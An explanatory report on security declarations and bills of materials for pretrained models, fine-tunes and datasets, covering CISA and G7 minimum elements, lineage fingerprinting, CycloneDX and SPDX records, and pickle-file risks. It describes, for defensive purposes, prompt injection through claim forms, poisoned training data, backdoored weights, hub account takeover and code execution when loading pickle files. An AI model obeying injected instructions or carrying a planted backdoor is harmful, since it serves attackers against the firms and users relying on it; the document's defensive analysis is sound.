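# Security declarations for pretrained models, fine-tunes and datasets

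## What a security declaration is and how bills of materials work

A security declaration is a machine-readable statement that the supplier of a machine-learning model or a dataset gives to the firm that builds it into a product. It identifies the item, describes how someone could attack it, lists the vulnerabilities the supplier knows about, and links to the evidence for those claims. The receiving firm uses it to decide whether to accept the item, accept it with safeguards, or refuse it.

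Suppliers of software and hardware already exchange documents of this kind. The most common is the bill of materials, a structured list of the parts in a product. Much of the practice around it also applies to models and datasets, but some does not. A programmer can learn what a software component does by reading it, but a model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can determine it just by reading the file.

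### Who passes what to whom

A supplier passes on a pretrained model, a fine-tune or a dataset, and an integrator builds it into a product or service. One firm is often both, as when it downloads a model, trains it further and sells the result.

A pretrained model is distributed as a file of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It can be distributed as a full set of weights or as an adapter, a small file of changes that works only on top of the original model. An integrator who receives an adapter therefore has to get the original from somewhere else, and the adapter's supplier may never have handled the copy that ends up in the product. Datasets are also distributed, either on their own or with a model so that the integrator can test or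 retrain it.

Weights and datasets are only part of what goes into an AI product. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, in a post for the software-industry group SAFECode, defines the "AI supply chain" as everything developers need to build, train and run a model: development environments, scripts and notebooks, software libraries, source code, hardware, training platforms, training data and weights. Developers take many of these from open-source collections, which makes their origin hard to trace. Ngo gives two examples of the resulting risks: tampered weights can produce malicious output, and an outdated library can leak sensitive data. Ordinary software remedies can deal with the outdated library, but a security declaration has to offer something new for tampered weights.

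In an invented example, a supplier downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for others to use. The model has 8 billion parameters (individual weights) of two bytes each, so the file is about 16 gigabytes. The supplier fine-tunes the model on 50,000 insurance claims, then ships the resulting weights and the dataset to a firm whose product reads claims from the public.

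No one in this chain has all the relevant information. The supplier knows the 50,000 claims but may know little about the text the original developer used to train the model. The integrator knows what its product does with the model's output but has seen neither round of training. Anyone who files a claim, honest or not, can add text to the model's input.

### One flaw in one library

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable, nested list of the components in a piece of software, their subcomponents, and so on. The current baseline for its contents is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 29 July 2026 with seventeen partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity authorities of Germany, France and Japan. It replaces a US version from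 2021.

The baseline has seventeen data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who wrote it, when, and with which tool. The other eight give each component's producer, name, version, licence, identifiers, relationship to other components, hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. The two dominant file formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and CISA advises firms to accept any widely used format.

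An ordinary case, again invented, shows how this works. Claimants attach PDF files, so the integrator's programmers chose a document toolkit to open them. The toolkit depends on a small open-source PDF library that the programmers didn't choose and may never have heard of. A researcher then announces that every version of the library before 4.2 has a flaw that lets an attacker use a specially made PDF to run code on the machine that opens it.

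The integrator searches its SBOMs for the library's identifier. The search takes minutes and finds one product, the claims reader, which contains version 4.1 inside the toolkit. Without SBOMs, someone would have to check every product by hand, or write to every supplier and wait for replies.

A product that contains the faulty PDF library may still be safe, because the toolkit may never call the faulty function. The toolkit's producer can publish a security advisory, a notice about the status of a vulnerability, in a format such as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). A VEX statement is machine-readable and states whether a particular product is affected by a particular vulnerability. If the product is affected, the integrator installs the fixed version or switches PDF attachments off until one exists. Otherwise, the integrator can leave the update for its normal schedule. According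 to CISA, the SBOM quickly shows where a vulnerable component is, and the advisory narrows the search to the components actually at risk, which saves the receiver needless work when a trusted source finds no real danger.

Cases like this one drove the adoption of SBOMs. Ngo says the SolarWinds attack and the vulnerability in Log4j, a logging library, prompted the push for more transparency about software components.

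The procedure works because the flaw sits in one software component with a name and a version number. Every copy of version 4.1 has the flaw, and version 4.2 does not. It also works because the toolkit's producer can read the code and establish whether anything calls the faulty function. If a researcher instead announced that the 8-billion-parameter model obeys instructions hidden inside a claim form, the integrator could still search for the model's name but would have much more trouble with the rest of the procedure.

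### Parts lists for hardware, and a chip they cannot catch

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is the same kind of list for physical parts. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) gives purchasers and vendors a voluntary template, which a task force of government agencies and companies drew up. (CISA now keeps its announcement of the framework among its archived content, so a firm that plans to adopt the template should check that the agency still maintains it.)

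For a chip, the fields cover the supplier, manufacturer, plant name and manufacturing location; the firm that assembled and tested the chip, and where; and the part numbers, version, process node (the generation of manufacturing technology, in nanometres) and lot or date code. Purchasers can use such a list for compliance, security and maintaining supply. For instance, a firm can search the location fields for Shenzhen to find out how a shutdown there affects its products.

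When a government bans certain suppliers, a vendor can attest that its product complies, but CISA notes in the 2023 framework that the attestation holds only for the day the vendor makes it. The government may extend the list of banned suppliers the following month. An HBOM stays useful because the purchaser can check the same parts against the new list. For the same reason, a security declaration for a model should include facts about the model as well as the supplier's verdict on it. Attacks unknown at the time of delivery will turn up later, and the receiver can't search a past verdict of "safe" for information about them.

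The HBOM identifies the firm that tested a chip but has no field for the test results. It has a field for an "intrinsic identifier" of each component, but CISA gives no procedure for deriving one from the physical silicon. CISA also leaves to future work how a receiver would verify the provenance and integrity of the HBOM itself. The framework lists compromised and counterfeit components among its security uses. An HBOM can help identify them by showing an untrusted maker or a part number that does not fit, but these checks would not reveal a chip that an attacker altered at a trusted plant.

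*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) shows how small such an alteration can be. Most chip designers send their layouts to an outside foundry. The attacker in this study intercepts the layout file on the way, or works at the foundry, and swaps one standard cell (a ready-made block of logic) for another from the same library. The team used a public set of electron-microscope images of four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, to compare cells of equal width that perform different functions. All four libraries contained pairs that look the same, or nearly the same, in the images. Most were logical opposites, such as a gate that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The 28-nanometre library was markedly the most susceptible. The team then used such swaps to build a backdoor into an Ibex processor core that gives an attacker higher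 privileges than they should have.

Dorschel and colleagues state the limits of this result. "Indistinguishable" refers to images of the type and quality in that dataset. Costlier imaging that reveals the chemical treatment of the silicon could separate some of the pairs, and the team did not examine whether electrical testing would catch the swap. Still, such high-resolution inspection usually destroys the chip, so a purchaser can inspect only a sample of a delivery.

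The altered chip has the same maker, plant, part number, process node and lot code as an unaltered one, so an HBOM with CISA's fields would be identical for both. It would also be accurate, because it records where the part came from, and the attack doesn't change that. As a defence, Dorschel and colleagues recommend testing cell libraries for look-alike pairs in advance and keeping those pairs out of chips that need high assurance.

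Weights are partly easier to check. Copies of a file are exact, so the integrator in the insurance example can compute the hash of the 16-gigabyte file it received and compare it with the supplier's without destroying anything. A match is good evidence that nobody altered the file in transit, but it doesn't show what the file contained when the supplier computed the hash. If someone had already slipped poisoned records into the training data, the fine-tune would have the same name, base model and dataset title as a clean one. Its hash would differ from the clean version's, but the integrator would have no clean version to compare it with.

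### What an SBOM leaves out, and what a receiver can infer

Besides the data fields, CISA and its partners set out practices for writing and using an SBOM. One is that an SBOM should cover all the components of the software, including those that come in indirectly, as the PDF library did. The 2021 version required only the top level. The wider coverage is meant to let a receiver conclude that a newly reported vulnerability does not affect the software if the SBOM does not list the vulnerable component.

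This strong promise depends on the list being complete. An SBOM may link to other SBOMs for its subcomponents, but the receiver must then have access to all of them. A signature shows that the list arrived as its author wrote it, but not that the author included everything. CISA's minimum elements don't include completeness checks, but CISA points receivers to tools that analyse compiled programs and can detect components missing from the SBOM.

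The rule also applies to the ordinary software around a model. The claims reader contains a library that loads the weights and runs them, and a flaw in that library works like the flaw in the PDF library. For learned behaviour, knowing whether a fine-tune descends from an affected model doesn't establish whether it shares the weakness. Suppose a researcher shows that a certain open-weight model is vulnerable to prompt injection, meaning that it obeys instructions an attacker places in a document. If the integrator finds that its fine-tune descends from a different model, it has learned almost nothing, because models that different developers trained on different data can share this weakness. If the fine-tune does descend from the model in the report, further training may have weakened the tendency, strengthened it or left it alone, and only a test will show which. The integrator can't rule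 out this weakness by confirming that a component is absent, as it could with a software flaw, because obeying the text of a claim form is something the whole model does.

The rule still applies to some extent when the problem lies in an ingredient. If someone discovers that an attacker planted records in a public dataset, an integrator whose model never used that dataset has good reason not to worry. But to establish that, the integrator needs a complete lineage, the full chain of models and datasets behind the fine-tune. The insurance supplier can vouch for its 50,000 claims but probably not for the original developer's training data, and the planted records may have been copied into other collections under other names. The integrator also cannot get the answer by analyzing the model, as it could with a compiled program, because no tool reliably recovers the list of training datasets from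 a set of weights.

A further difficulty is that CISA's 2026 minimum elements define a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. The claims reader needs the weights to operate, but the weights do not need the training data, which could be deleted after training without changing how the model runs. Read literally, the definition does not cover the training data, even though that data shaped the model's answers.

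CISA's baseline also lets an SBOM leave out models and datasets. "An SBOM may exclude non-code files", CISA writes, although it may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. This makes sense for ordinary software, where listing every icon and help page would bury the important parts. But a weights file is an array of numbers and a dataset is a collection of records, so neither is code in the usual sense. The integrator could publish an SBOM for its claims reader that lists the web server, the document toolkit and the PDF library, omits the model and the 50,000 claims, and still meets the baseline. The hash field is also designed for code, since CISA defines it for executable files.

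The baseline can cover models, since CISA names AI systems among the possible components and a careful author could list the weights as a security-relevant file. The agencies also acknowledge that AI systems may have components that the minimum elements do not capture. They add no fields for these components, but refer readers to separate guidance on AI that CISA and its G7 partners issued in May 2026. Ngo, writing from a practitioner's perspective, similarly concludes that an SBOM for an AI system may contain nothing about training data, pretrained models or weights, so that risks specific to AI go unnoticed. A bill of materials that does list models and datasets is usually called an AIBOM, though some bodies prefer "SBOM for AI". A security declaration needs that inventory as its starting point and adds the attack surface (all the points at which an attacker can influence the component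 or get information out of it), the known vulnerabilities and the evidence.

The practice that transfers best to models is stating why information is missing. If an SBOM lacks required information, its author should say whether they do not know it or are withholding it. The 2021 version grouped both as "known unknowns", and CISA separated them after organisations complained of the ambiguity. Authors should also give receivers a way to ask about security-related information that they removed, and a receiver may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about a component.

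Both kinds of gap are common with models. Ngo notes that suppliers may deliberately hold back details of datasets that contain patient records, customer behaviour or trade secrets, and that for a closed model the receiver may get little more than a vendor name, a version and a file hash. The insurance supplier also has gaps in its own knowledge, because it cannot report what the base model's developer never published. The integrator cannot tell from a blank field which kind of gap it faces, but its response depends on the difference. If the supplier is withholding how it selected the 50,000 claims, the integrator can ask, offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, or make disclosure a condition of purchase. If the supplier does not know what went into the base model, asking won't help, and the integrator has to test the model itself, limit what the model can do in the product, or accept the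 risk.

The idea of asking AI suppliers for a declaration predates all of these AI inventories. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM Research, proposed one modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance, usually based on its own tests, that a product meets a standard. Its questions already included how someone could attack or abuse the service, and whether the supplier had checked it against adversarial attacks, by what methods and with what results. The declaration was voluntary and covered finished AI services rather than the models and datasets inside them. Suppliers answered in free text and could reply "N/A" or "Proprietary". In the paper's sample declaration for a fictitious fingerprint-checking service, the supplier replies "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors the service for declining performance,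 and says it did no further due diligence on its training datasets, which it found on the internet.

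## Recording what the model or dataset is and what it was made from

A firm can't use a statement about a model's weaknesses unless it knows which model the statement is about. A security declaration therefore starts with the name, version and hash, which software suppliers also use to identify their software. It then lists the base model, the training datasets and the licences that apply to them.

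Two documents from 2026 propose lists of such entries. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, through which the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies cooperate, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* on 12 May. A month later, *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), criticised that list and offered a shorter one. The two lists largely agree on how to identify a model, and both allow the same mistakes.

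### Name, version and identifier

Suppose the supplier in the insurance example calls its fine-tune "claims-reader-8b". Another firm could use the same name. Friedman and Leiserson warn that organisations reuse and abbreviate model names, so a receiver should not rely on the name alone.

On a model hub, a site where developers publish models for others to download, a model's full name combines an account name with a repository name, as in "example-supplier/claims-reader-8b". This name is unique at any one moment but not necessarily over time. If the supplier closes its account and the hub lets a newcomer register the old account name, the newcomer can upload a different model under the same full name. An integrator whose build script fetches the model by name would then receive the newcomer's file, and the names in the integrator's records would still match.

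A version number should prevent this, but not all model developers number their releases. The owner of a repository can also replace the weights without changing the name, and a script that downloads the latest copy gets whatever is there that day. According to the G7 list, the author should write "unknown" if the producer gives no version. A commit identifier is more useful. The hub's version-control system computes one for each saved state of the repository, so it always refers to the same files.

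A package URL, or purl, combines the hub, account, repository and version in one string that software can read. The G7 group lists it among the common identifiers that a receiver can use to look up a model in vulnerability databases. For the insurance model, the string might be `pkg:huggingface/example-supplier/claims-reader-8b@4f1c...`, where the characters after the @ sign are the start of the commit identifier. If a newcomer took over the account, a request for that commit would fail, because different files produce a different identifier. A purl without the commit could lead to the newcomer's files, just as the model's name could.

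### Hashes of weights and of datasets

A hash identifies one exact file, so a model distributed in several encodings has several hashes. Copying the supplier's weights into another file format changes the hash but not the model's behavior. Compressing the weights from two bytes per number to half a byte, so that the model runs on a cheaper machine, changes both the hash and the weights themselves. Only new tests can show whether the compressed copy keeps the properties that the supplier declared.

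The integrator can't tell from a hash mismatch whether somebody re-encoded the model, fine-tuned it or planted a backdoor in it. Anyone who re-encodes a model should therefore issue a new entry with a new hash and record the hash of the file they started from.

The declaration also has to state which files the hash covers, since the G7 group allows a hash of the weights, of the model file or of other related files. A language model normally comes with configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. An attacker could change these files without changing the hash of the weights.

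The 50,000 insurance claims fit in one file, so the supplier can hash them in the same way. Friedman and Leiserson note that hashing is harder for very large datasets and for loose collections, such as the documents in a shared repository. They would accept any cryptographic identifier that uniquely identifies one version of the data and reveals tampering.

If a dataset consists of web links, an ordinary hash of it doesn't cover the linked content. Some large image datasets are distributed as a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Suppose a publisher hashes a list of a million addresses in January. By June, some site owners have replaced their pictures and others have let their domain names lapse. An attacker buys a few of the lapsed domains and puts altered pictures at the old addresses. An integrator who downloads the dataset in June finds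 that the hash of the list still matches, and trains on the attacker's pictures. Under the G7 list, a publisher should provide a hash of "the dataset file", and a hash of the address list would satisfy this.

A supplier can close most of this gap by hashing the pictures it downloaded and recording the date. Later users can then discard every picture whose hash differs. They will lose some harmless pictures, because resizing a picture changes its hash. The check also cannot detect pictures that an attacker altered before the supplier first downloaded them.

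### Producer, base model, training data and licence

"Producer" is ambiguous when several firms have worked on a model. The G7 group allows multiple entries, for the companies involved in pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning. Friedman and Leiserson instead use two fields: the supplier, from whom the receiver got the model, and the origin, the organisation that created, trained or published it. This is easier to act on, because an integrator needs to contact the supplier about a tampered file but the base model's developer about a weakness from the original training. With a single field, a firm that only re-uploaded someone else's weights could appear as their maker.

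Suppliers omit the base model more often than any other entry. Hugging Face, a public hub with nearly three million model repositories, has a metadata field for it, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the field is optional and unverified. The paper cites a measurement that more than 60% of the hub's models document no parent. Some stated origins are also false. In June 2024, for example, it emerged that a project called Llama3-V had substantially copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

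A missing or false record of the parent model matters for security because fine-tunes inherit some weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites earlier work in which adversarial prompts optimised against a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tunes than prompts optimised against unrelated models. It also cites a backdoor detection method that relies on the base model's weights and performs worse without them. A fine-tune's descent from a vulnerable model is therefore a good reason to test it before others. An adapter's supplier should give the base model's name, commit and hash.

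The G7 group puts lineage in its "Model description" element, along with capabilities, limitations and software dependencies. A person can read it there, but an integrator with 200 models cannot reliably search that many free-text descriptions for descendants of one base model. The G7 list also has a separate element for dependency relationships, where an author can record that one component is "largely derived from" another. Friedman and Leiserson give lineage its own field.

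Training datasets raise the same problems of naming and versioning, and suppliers have stronger reasons to withhold information about them. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the information will often be missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and have the author record that the information is missing. A dataset's name is also weak evidence of its contents because it may contain parts of other datasets, and the G7 and IST lists both include what a dataset was derived from.

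The licence determines whether the integrator may modify the weights, for instance to train away a weakness. The G7 group's version of the licence entry also specifies whether the weights, architecture, data and training are open, which determines how much the integrator can inspect. A typical error is for a supplier to put its own permissive licence on a fine-tune and omit the base model's restrictions. The declaration should list the licences of the base model, the fine-tune and each dataset separately.

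### Testing the declared ancestry

An integrator that has a model's weights can check the declared base model by comparing the two models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Models trained separately from different random starting points have unrelated weights, even if they use the same architecture and data.

The simplest test computes the cosine similarity between the corresponding weights of two models, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir built this into a free tool that reads only a sample of the weights. For each large weight matrix, the tool picks 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, at positions that depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this means downloading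 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. The tool combines the similarity with three other signals, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, into a probability. It identifies a parent model only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 public models whose publishers had documented their parentage, comparing each with 8 candidate base models. That gave 13 true pairs and 107 false ones. The tool ranked the right parent first in all 13 cases and made no false match. It also linked a compressed copy of Mistral-7B to the original, which a hash can't do. The similarity was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. However, the benchmark is too small to rule out a false-match rate of nearly 3%, even if the 107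 false pairs were independent of one another.

Direct comparison of weights gets less reliable as the changes get larger. *SELF* (2025) tested an older fingerprint based on such comparison, which missed some of six fine-tunes of Llama2-7B. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found clear drops in similarity on some fine-tuned models. In *AttnDiff* (2026), the same kind of fingerprint collapsed after aggressive structured pruning, which shrinks a model by removing whole parts of the network. All three papers introduce a replacement that did better in the same tests, so the comparisons come from people promoting a rival method. Still, the results in all three indicate that a low similarity score alone doesn't prove a model is unrelated to its alleged parent.

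A supplier may also hide the ancestry on purpose. It can reorder the internal units of a network and rescale their connections so that the model gives exactly the same outputs while its weights look different. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, designed a test that resists this. Most current language models consist of stacked blocks, each of which adds a correction to the data passing through it. In the simplest case a block has an input matrix W_in and an output matrix W_out. Thakur and Khoury multiply them to get M = W_out W_in, and in this product the effects of reordering and rescaling cancel out. They then split M into two parts:

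M = (tr(M)/d) · I + E

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, d is the number of its rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training produces a strong first part in any network of this type, so it reveals nothing about ancestry, and Thakur and Khoury discard it. The remainder E is specific to one training run and its descendants. For two models A and B with L blocks each, the score is the average cosine similarity of the remainders, after an algorithm has paired up the blocks:

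score(A, B) = (1/L) · Σ cos(E_A, E_B)

The verifier declares the models related if the score is higher than any that A reaches with a reference set of independently trained models.

In a controlled test on small language models of about 30 million parameters, Thakur and Khoury scored 45 pairs of models, 21 of them related. Every related pair scored above every unrelated one. The related pairs included models they had fine-tuned, pruned and compressed. Disguising the weights left the score unchanged, while simpler comparisons lost their margin between related and unrelated pairs or failed. The test also correctly sorted ten public models with the LLaMA-2 architecture into three descendants and seven independent models.

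The evidence for larger models is weaker than the perfect scores suggest. The insurance model has more than 250 times as many parameters as the models in the controlled test. Under Thakur and Khoury's rule, a reference set of n independent models limits the chance of a false match to 1/(n + 1), so a set of seven limits it only to one in eight.

The score can establish that the insurance fine-tune and another model share an ancestor, but not which of the two came first. It also works only if both have the same number of layers and the same width. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* proposes a way to work out the order without access to the weights. It uses the log-likelihoods that models return, which reflect the probability each model assigns to a given answer for a given input, and looks for the increase that fine-tuning produces. This could help with a closed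 model if its supplier lets customers see those values.

Tests that compare weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model from scratch to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The new model may behave much like the old one, but it inherits no weights. Bin Adil and Aamir also concede that deliberate evasion has defeated fingerprints that researchers had believed robust.

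An integrator should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to question the supplier. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs typically reached 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, and the dispute continued in the press because no neutral party could rerun the analysis. In such a case, a contract that lets the integrator ask for training records would be more useful than a more precise correlation.

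### The G7 elements and the shorter IST list

The G7 group's minimum elements come on top of an ordinary SBOM. The group sorts them into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself: author, signature, tool, date, dependency relationships |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system: components, data flow, inputs and outputs, intended application |
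| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, producer, description, hash, training, licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Name, content, identifier, hash, provenance, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to an HBOM |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, compliance, a link to the security policy, a link to vulnerability records |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational performance |

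That makes 50 elements, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48. More than 30 of them describe models, datasets or the bill of materials itself, and very few deal with attacks. For vulnerabilities, the supplier links to a database or repository, and the group's example is a static link to the provider's security page. The only element for robustness, "Security metrics", doesn't specify which attacks to test, how to run the tests or how to report the results. Known weaknesses go into "Model description" along with the other information recorded there.

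None of the 50 elements is specifically for attack surface. The closest are "System data flow" and "System input/output properties", but these describe the finished product. The insurance supplier couldn't fill them in because it doesn't know that claimants will be able to put text into the model's input. A supplier could complete every element, and link to an empty security page, without telling the integrator how someone might attack the model.

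Friedman, who led work on SBOMs at two US government agencies, and Leiserson have different objections. Their memo compares the G7 document with the first US minimum elements, which set a baseline in 2021. The G7 group states that its elements are not mandatory, and Friedman and Leiserson argue that a non-mandatory list can't serve as a baseline. They also find some elements too open-ended. Two suppliers could describe their "security controls" or "model input-output properties" so differently that no program could compare the answers, so the field would first need to agree on vocabularies. Finally, they object that the agencies wrote the list without the broad participation of industry, open-source developers and researchers that made SBOMs workable.

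Their own list has 21 fields. They offer it as a starting point for discussion and combine it with proposals for procurement rules. Nine fields describe models: name, identifiers, version, supplier, origin, lineage, licence, integrity reference (a hash or equivalent) and supporting documentation. Twelve describe datasets: name, version or date, location, integrity reference, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator, origin, lineage, country of origin and processing history. They admit the last four dataset fields are hard to standardise. A dataset from many countries has no single country of origin, and a firm that received its data already cleaned may not know what was removed.

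The case for the wider G7 list is that a receiver could use the IST fields to trace a model but would learn nothing from them about its security. None of the 21 covers vulnerabilities, test results or safeguards, except through a link to supporting documentation. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AIBOM can't reveal every security problem, and they want to leave security controls out until people have agreed on how to describe them. But an integrator has to decide about the insurance model now, and a free-text account of its protections against prompt injection is better than none, even if only a person can read it.

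The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the wider list could also help organisations meet at least some obligations under the EU's AI Act. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the list to change as the technology develops.

Friedman and Leiserson are right that software can only check fields with fixed meanings, and the 21 fields are a sensible core for such checks. The G7 headings can be used for the remaining information as long as the supplier and integrator agree on what goes under them. For example, they could agree to record the attack success rate, the attack method and the number of attempts under "Security metrics".

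### The insurance model in CycloneDX and SPDX

Both lists specify what information to record, but not the file format. The two common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now describe models and datasets. In August 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security raised the minimum versions in its guideline to CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1 (BSI, 2025). These are reasonable minimums for AI components too.

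In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model", and a dataset is one of the type "data". A proposal for the SBOM-checking tool sbomqs, *Minimum Elements*, maps German suggestions for AI bills of materials onto these types and puts training techniques into a block called "modelCard". A shortened record for the insurance model might look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
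  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "claims-reader-8b",
      "version": "2.1",
      "supplier": { "name": "Example Supplier" },
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-supplier/claims-reader-8b@4f1c...",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b0e..." }],
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "name": "Open Base Community Licence" } }],
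      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "open-base-8b",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/base-developer/open-base-8b@c27a...",
          "properties": [{
            "name": "example:training-data",
            "value": "unknown to supplier"
          }]
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": { "datasets": [{ "ref": "claims-50k" }] }
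      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "claims-50k",
      "name": "Insurance claims, 50,000 records",
      "version": "2026-03-01",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e51d..." }]
    }
  ]
}
```

The "pedigree" block names the base model, and the reference under "modelCard" points to the 50,000 claims. The supplier has also used a custom property to record that it doesn't know what the base model's developer trained on. CycloneDX allows custom properties, but the integrator's software will ignore this one unless the two firms have agreed on its name.

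SPDX 3.0.1 has separate profiles for AI and datasets. It records the model and the dataset as separate packages and links the model to the dataset with a relationship such as "trained on". A CycloneDX record is probably easier for a person to read, because most of the information about the model is in one place. SPDX is convenient when many models share a dataset or the lineage is long, because software can follow each link. The SPDX AI profile also has fields for limitations and a safety risk assessment. Neither format has a dedicated AI field for the attack surface.

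Researchers who find something missing tend to add their own fields. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX 1.5 for secure research environments with a hash of the model file, a structured reference to the training data and its access conditions, and the settings under which the model runs, including its level of compression. These additions are useful, but other organisations' tools won't recognise them. Friedman and Leiserson see the main obstacle as a lack of agreement between organisations on what to put in the formats, which can already carry the data.

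### How much public models document

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much of this information public repositories supply. They collected records of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran a generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit, on each model. The generator reads the repository's metadata and model card (the publisher's description of the model), writes a CycloneDX file and scores it out of 100. Required fields, metadata and basic information about the component are worth up to 20 points each, the model card up to 30 and external references up to 10. The generator takes a further percentage off the score if a file lacks several important fields.

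The mean score was 54.31, and no file scored above 68.7. The categories differed far more than the models did.

| Category | Mean share of fields present |
|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% |
| Basic component information | 81.75% |
| External references | 68.02% |
| Metadata | 40.00% |
| Model card | 19.51% |

Only 39.35% of the files named any dataset. The share was 64.93% for models whose repositories cited a research paper and 35.35% for the rest. A licence appeared in 73.14% of the files, technical limitations in 16.74% and a safety risk assessment in 9.76%. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text, so an integrator that checked only whether the field was filled would have passed nearly all of them.

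A tool wrote all of these files, and the suppliers never saw them, so the numbers don't measure what suppliers would declare if a customer asked. The required fields score 100% because the tool fills them in. Some of the low numbers may also come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 repositories, although intended use is a standard heading in model cards, which suggests the tool often missed text that was there. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the extraction logic may affect which fields appear.

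The score also gives little weight to what a security team would look for first. The study's field-by-field results have no entry for a hash of the weights or for the base model, so a file could reach the top score without either. The insurance integrator can use a generated AIBOM to see quickly what a repository already discloses, then ask the supplier about the blank fields.

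## Describing the attack surface

Once the integrator knows which model and dataset it has, it needs to know how someone could attack them. Part of the attack surface is fixed when the supplier packages the files: their format, whether opening them runs code, and which scripts and templates come with them. The supplier can state these as facts, and the integrator can check them by inspecting the files. The rest comes from training, which determines which inputs cause wrong outputs and how much training data the model leaks. A declaration should list the two parts separately so that the integrator doesn't mistake estimates of the model's behaviour for facts about the files.

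### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many developers use it to save models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter. Most of the instructions build ordinary data, such as numbers, text and lists. Others import a Python function by name and call it with values from the file. The format needs these to restore complicated objects. To rebuild a matrix of weights, for instance, the instructions name a function that builds matrices and call it with the shape and the numbers.

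By default, the interpreter doesn't restrict which functions a file may name. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and the command then runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file. This happens during loading, so the attacker can take over the integrator's machine before the model has processed any claims. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces warnings about this danger back to 2011.

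Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, contains no instructions. Each file begins with a header that lists every matrix's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is numbers. To load a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of two-byte numbers, the loader finds the starting position and copies the next 33,554,432 bytes into memory. The format has no place to name a function, so a file can't make the loader call one. An attacker could still exploit a programming error in the loader, as with the PDF library, but safetensors has had independent security audits.

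One repository can contain both safetensors and pickle files. Kellas and colleagues note that developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy for older software. They also found fine-tunes of well-known safetensors models that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. A supplier should therefore declare the format of every file and delete any pickle file that the model doesn't need.

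A supplier that has to use pickle should state whether the model opens in a restricted loader, which lets the file call only approved functions. In the *PickleBall* tests, PyTorch's restricted loader stopped all 84 malicious models but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models will load, so integrators who use them lose the protection and may not notice.

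### Unsafe files on model hubs

Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3%), but it counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier count included older ones. New repositories probably use pickle less, but the old ones are still available for download.

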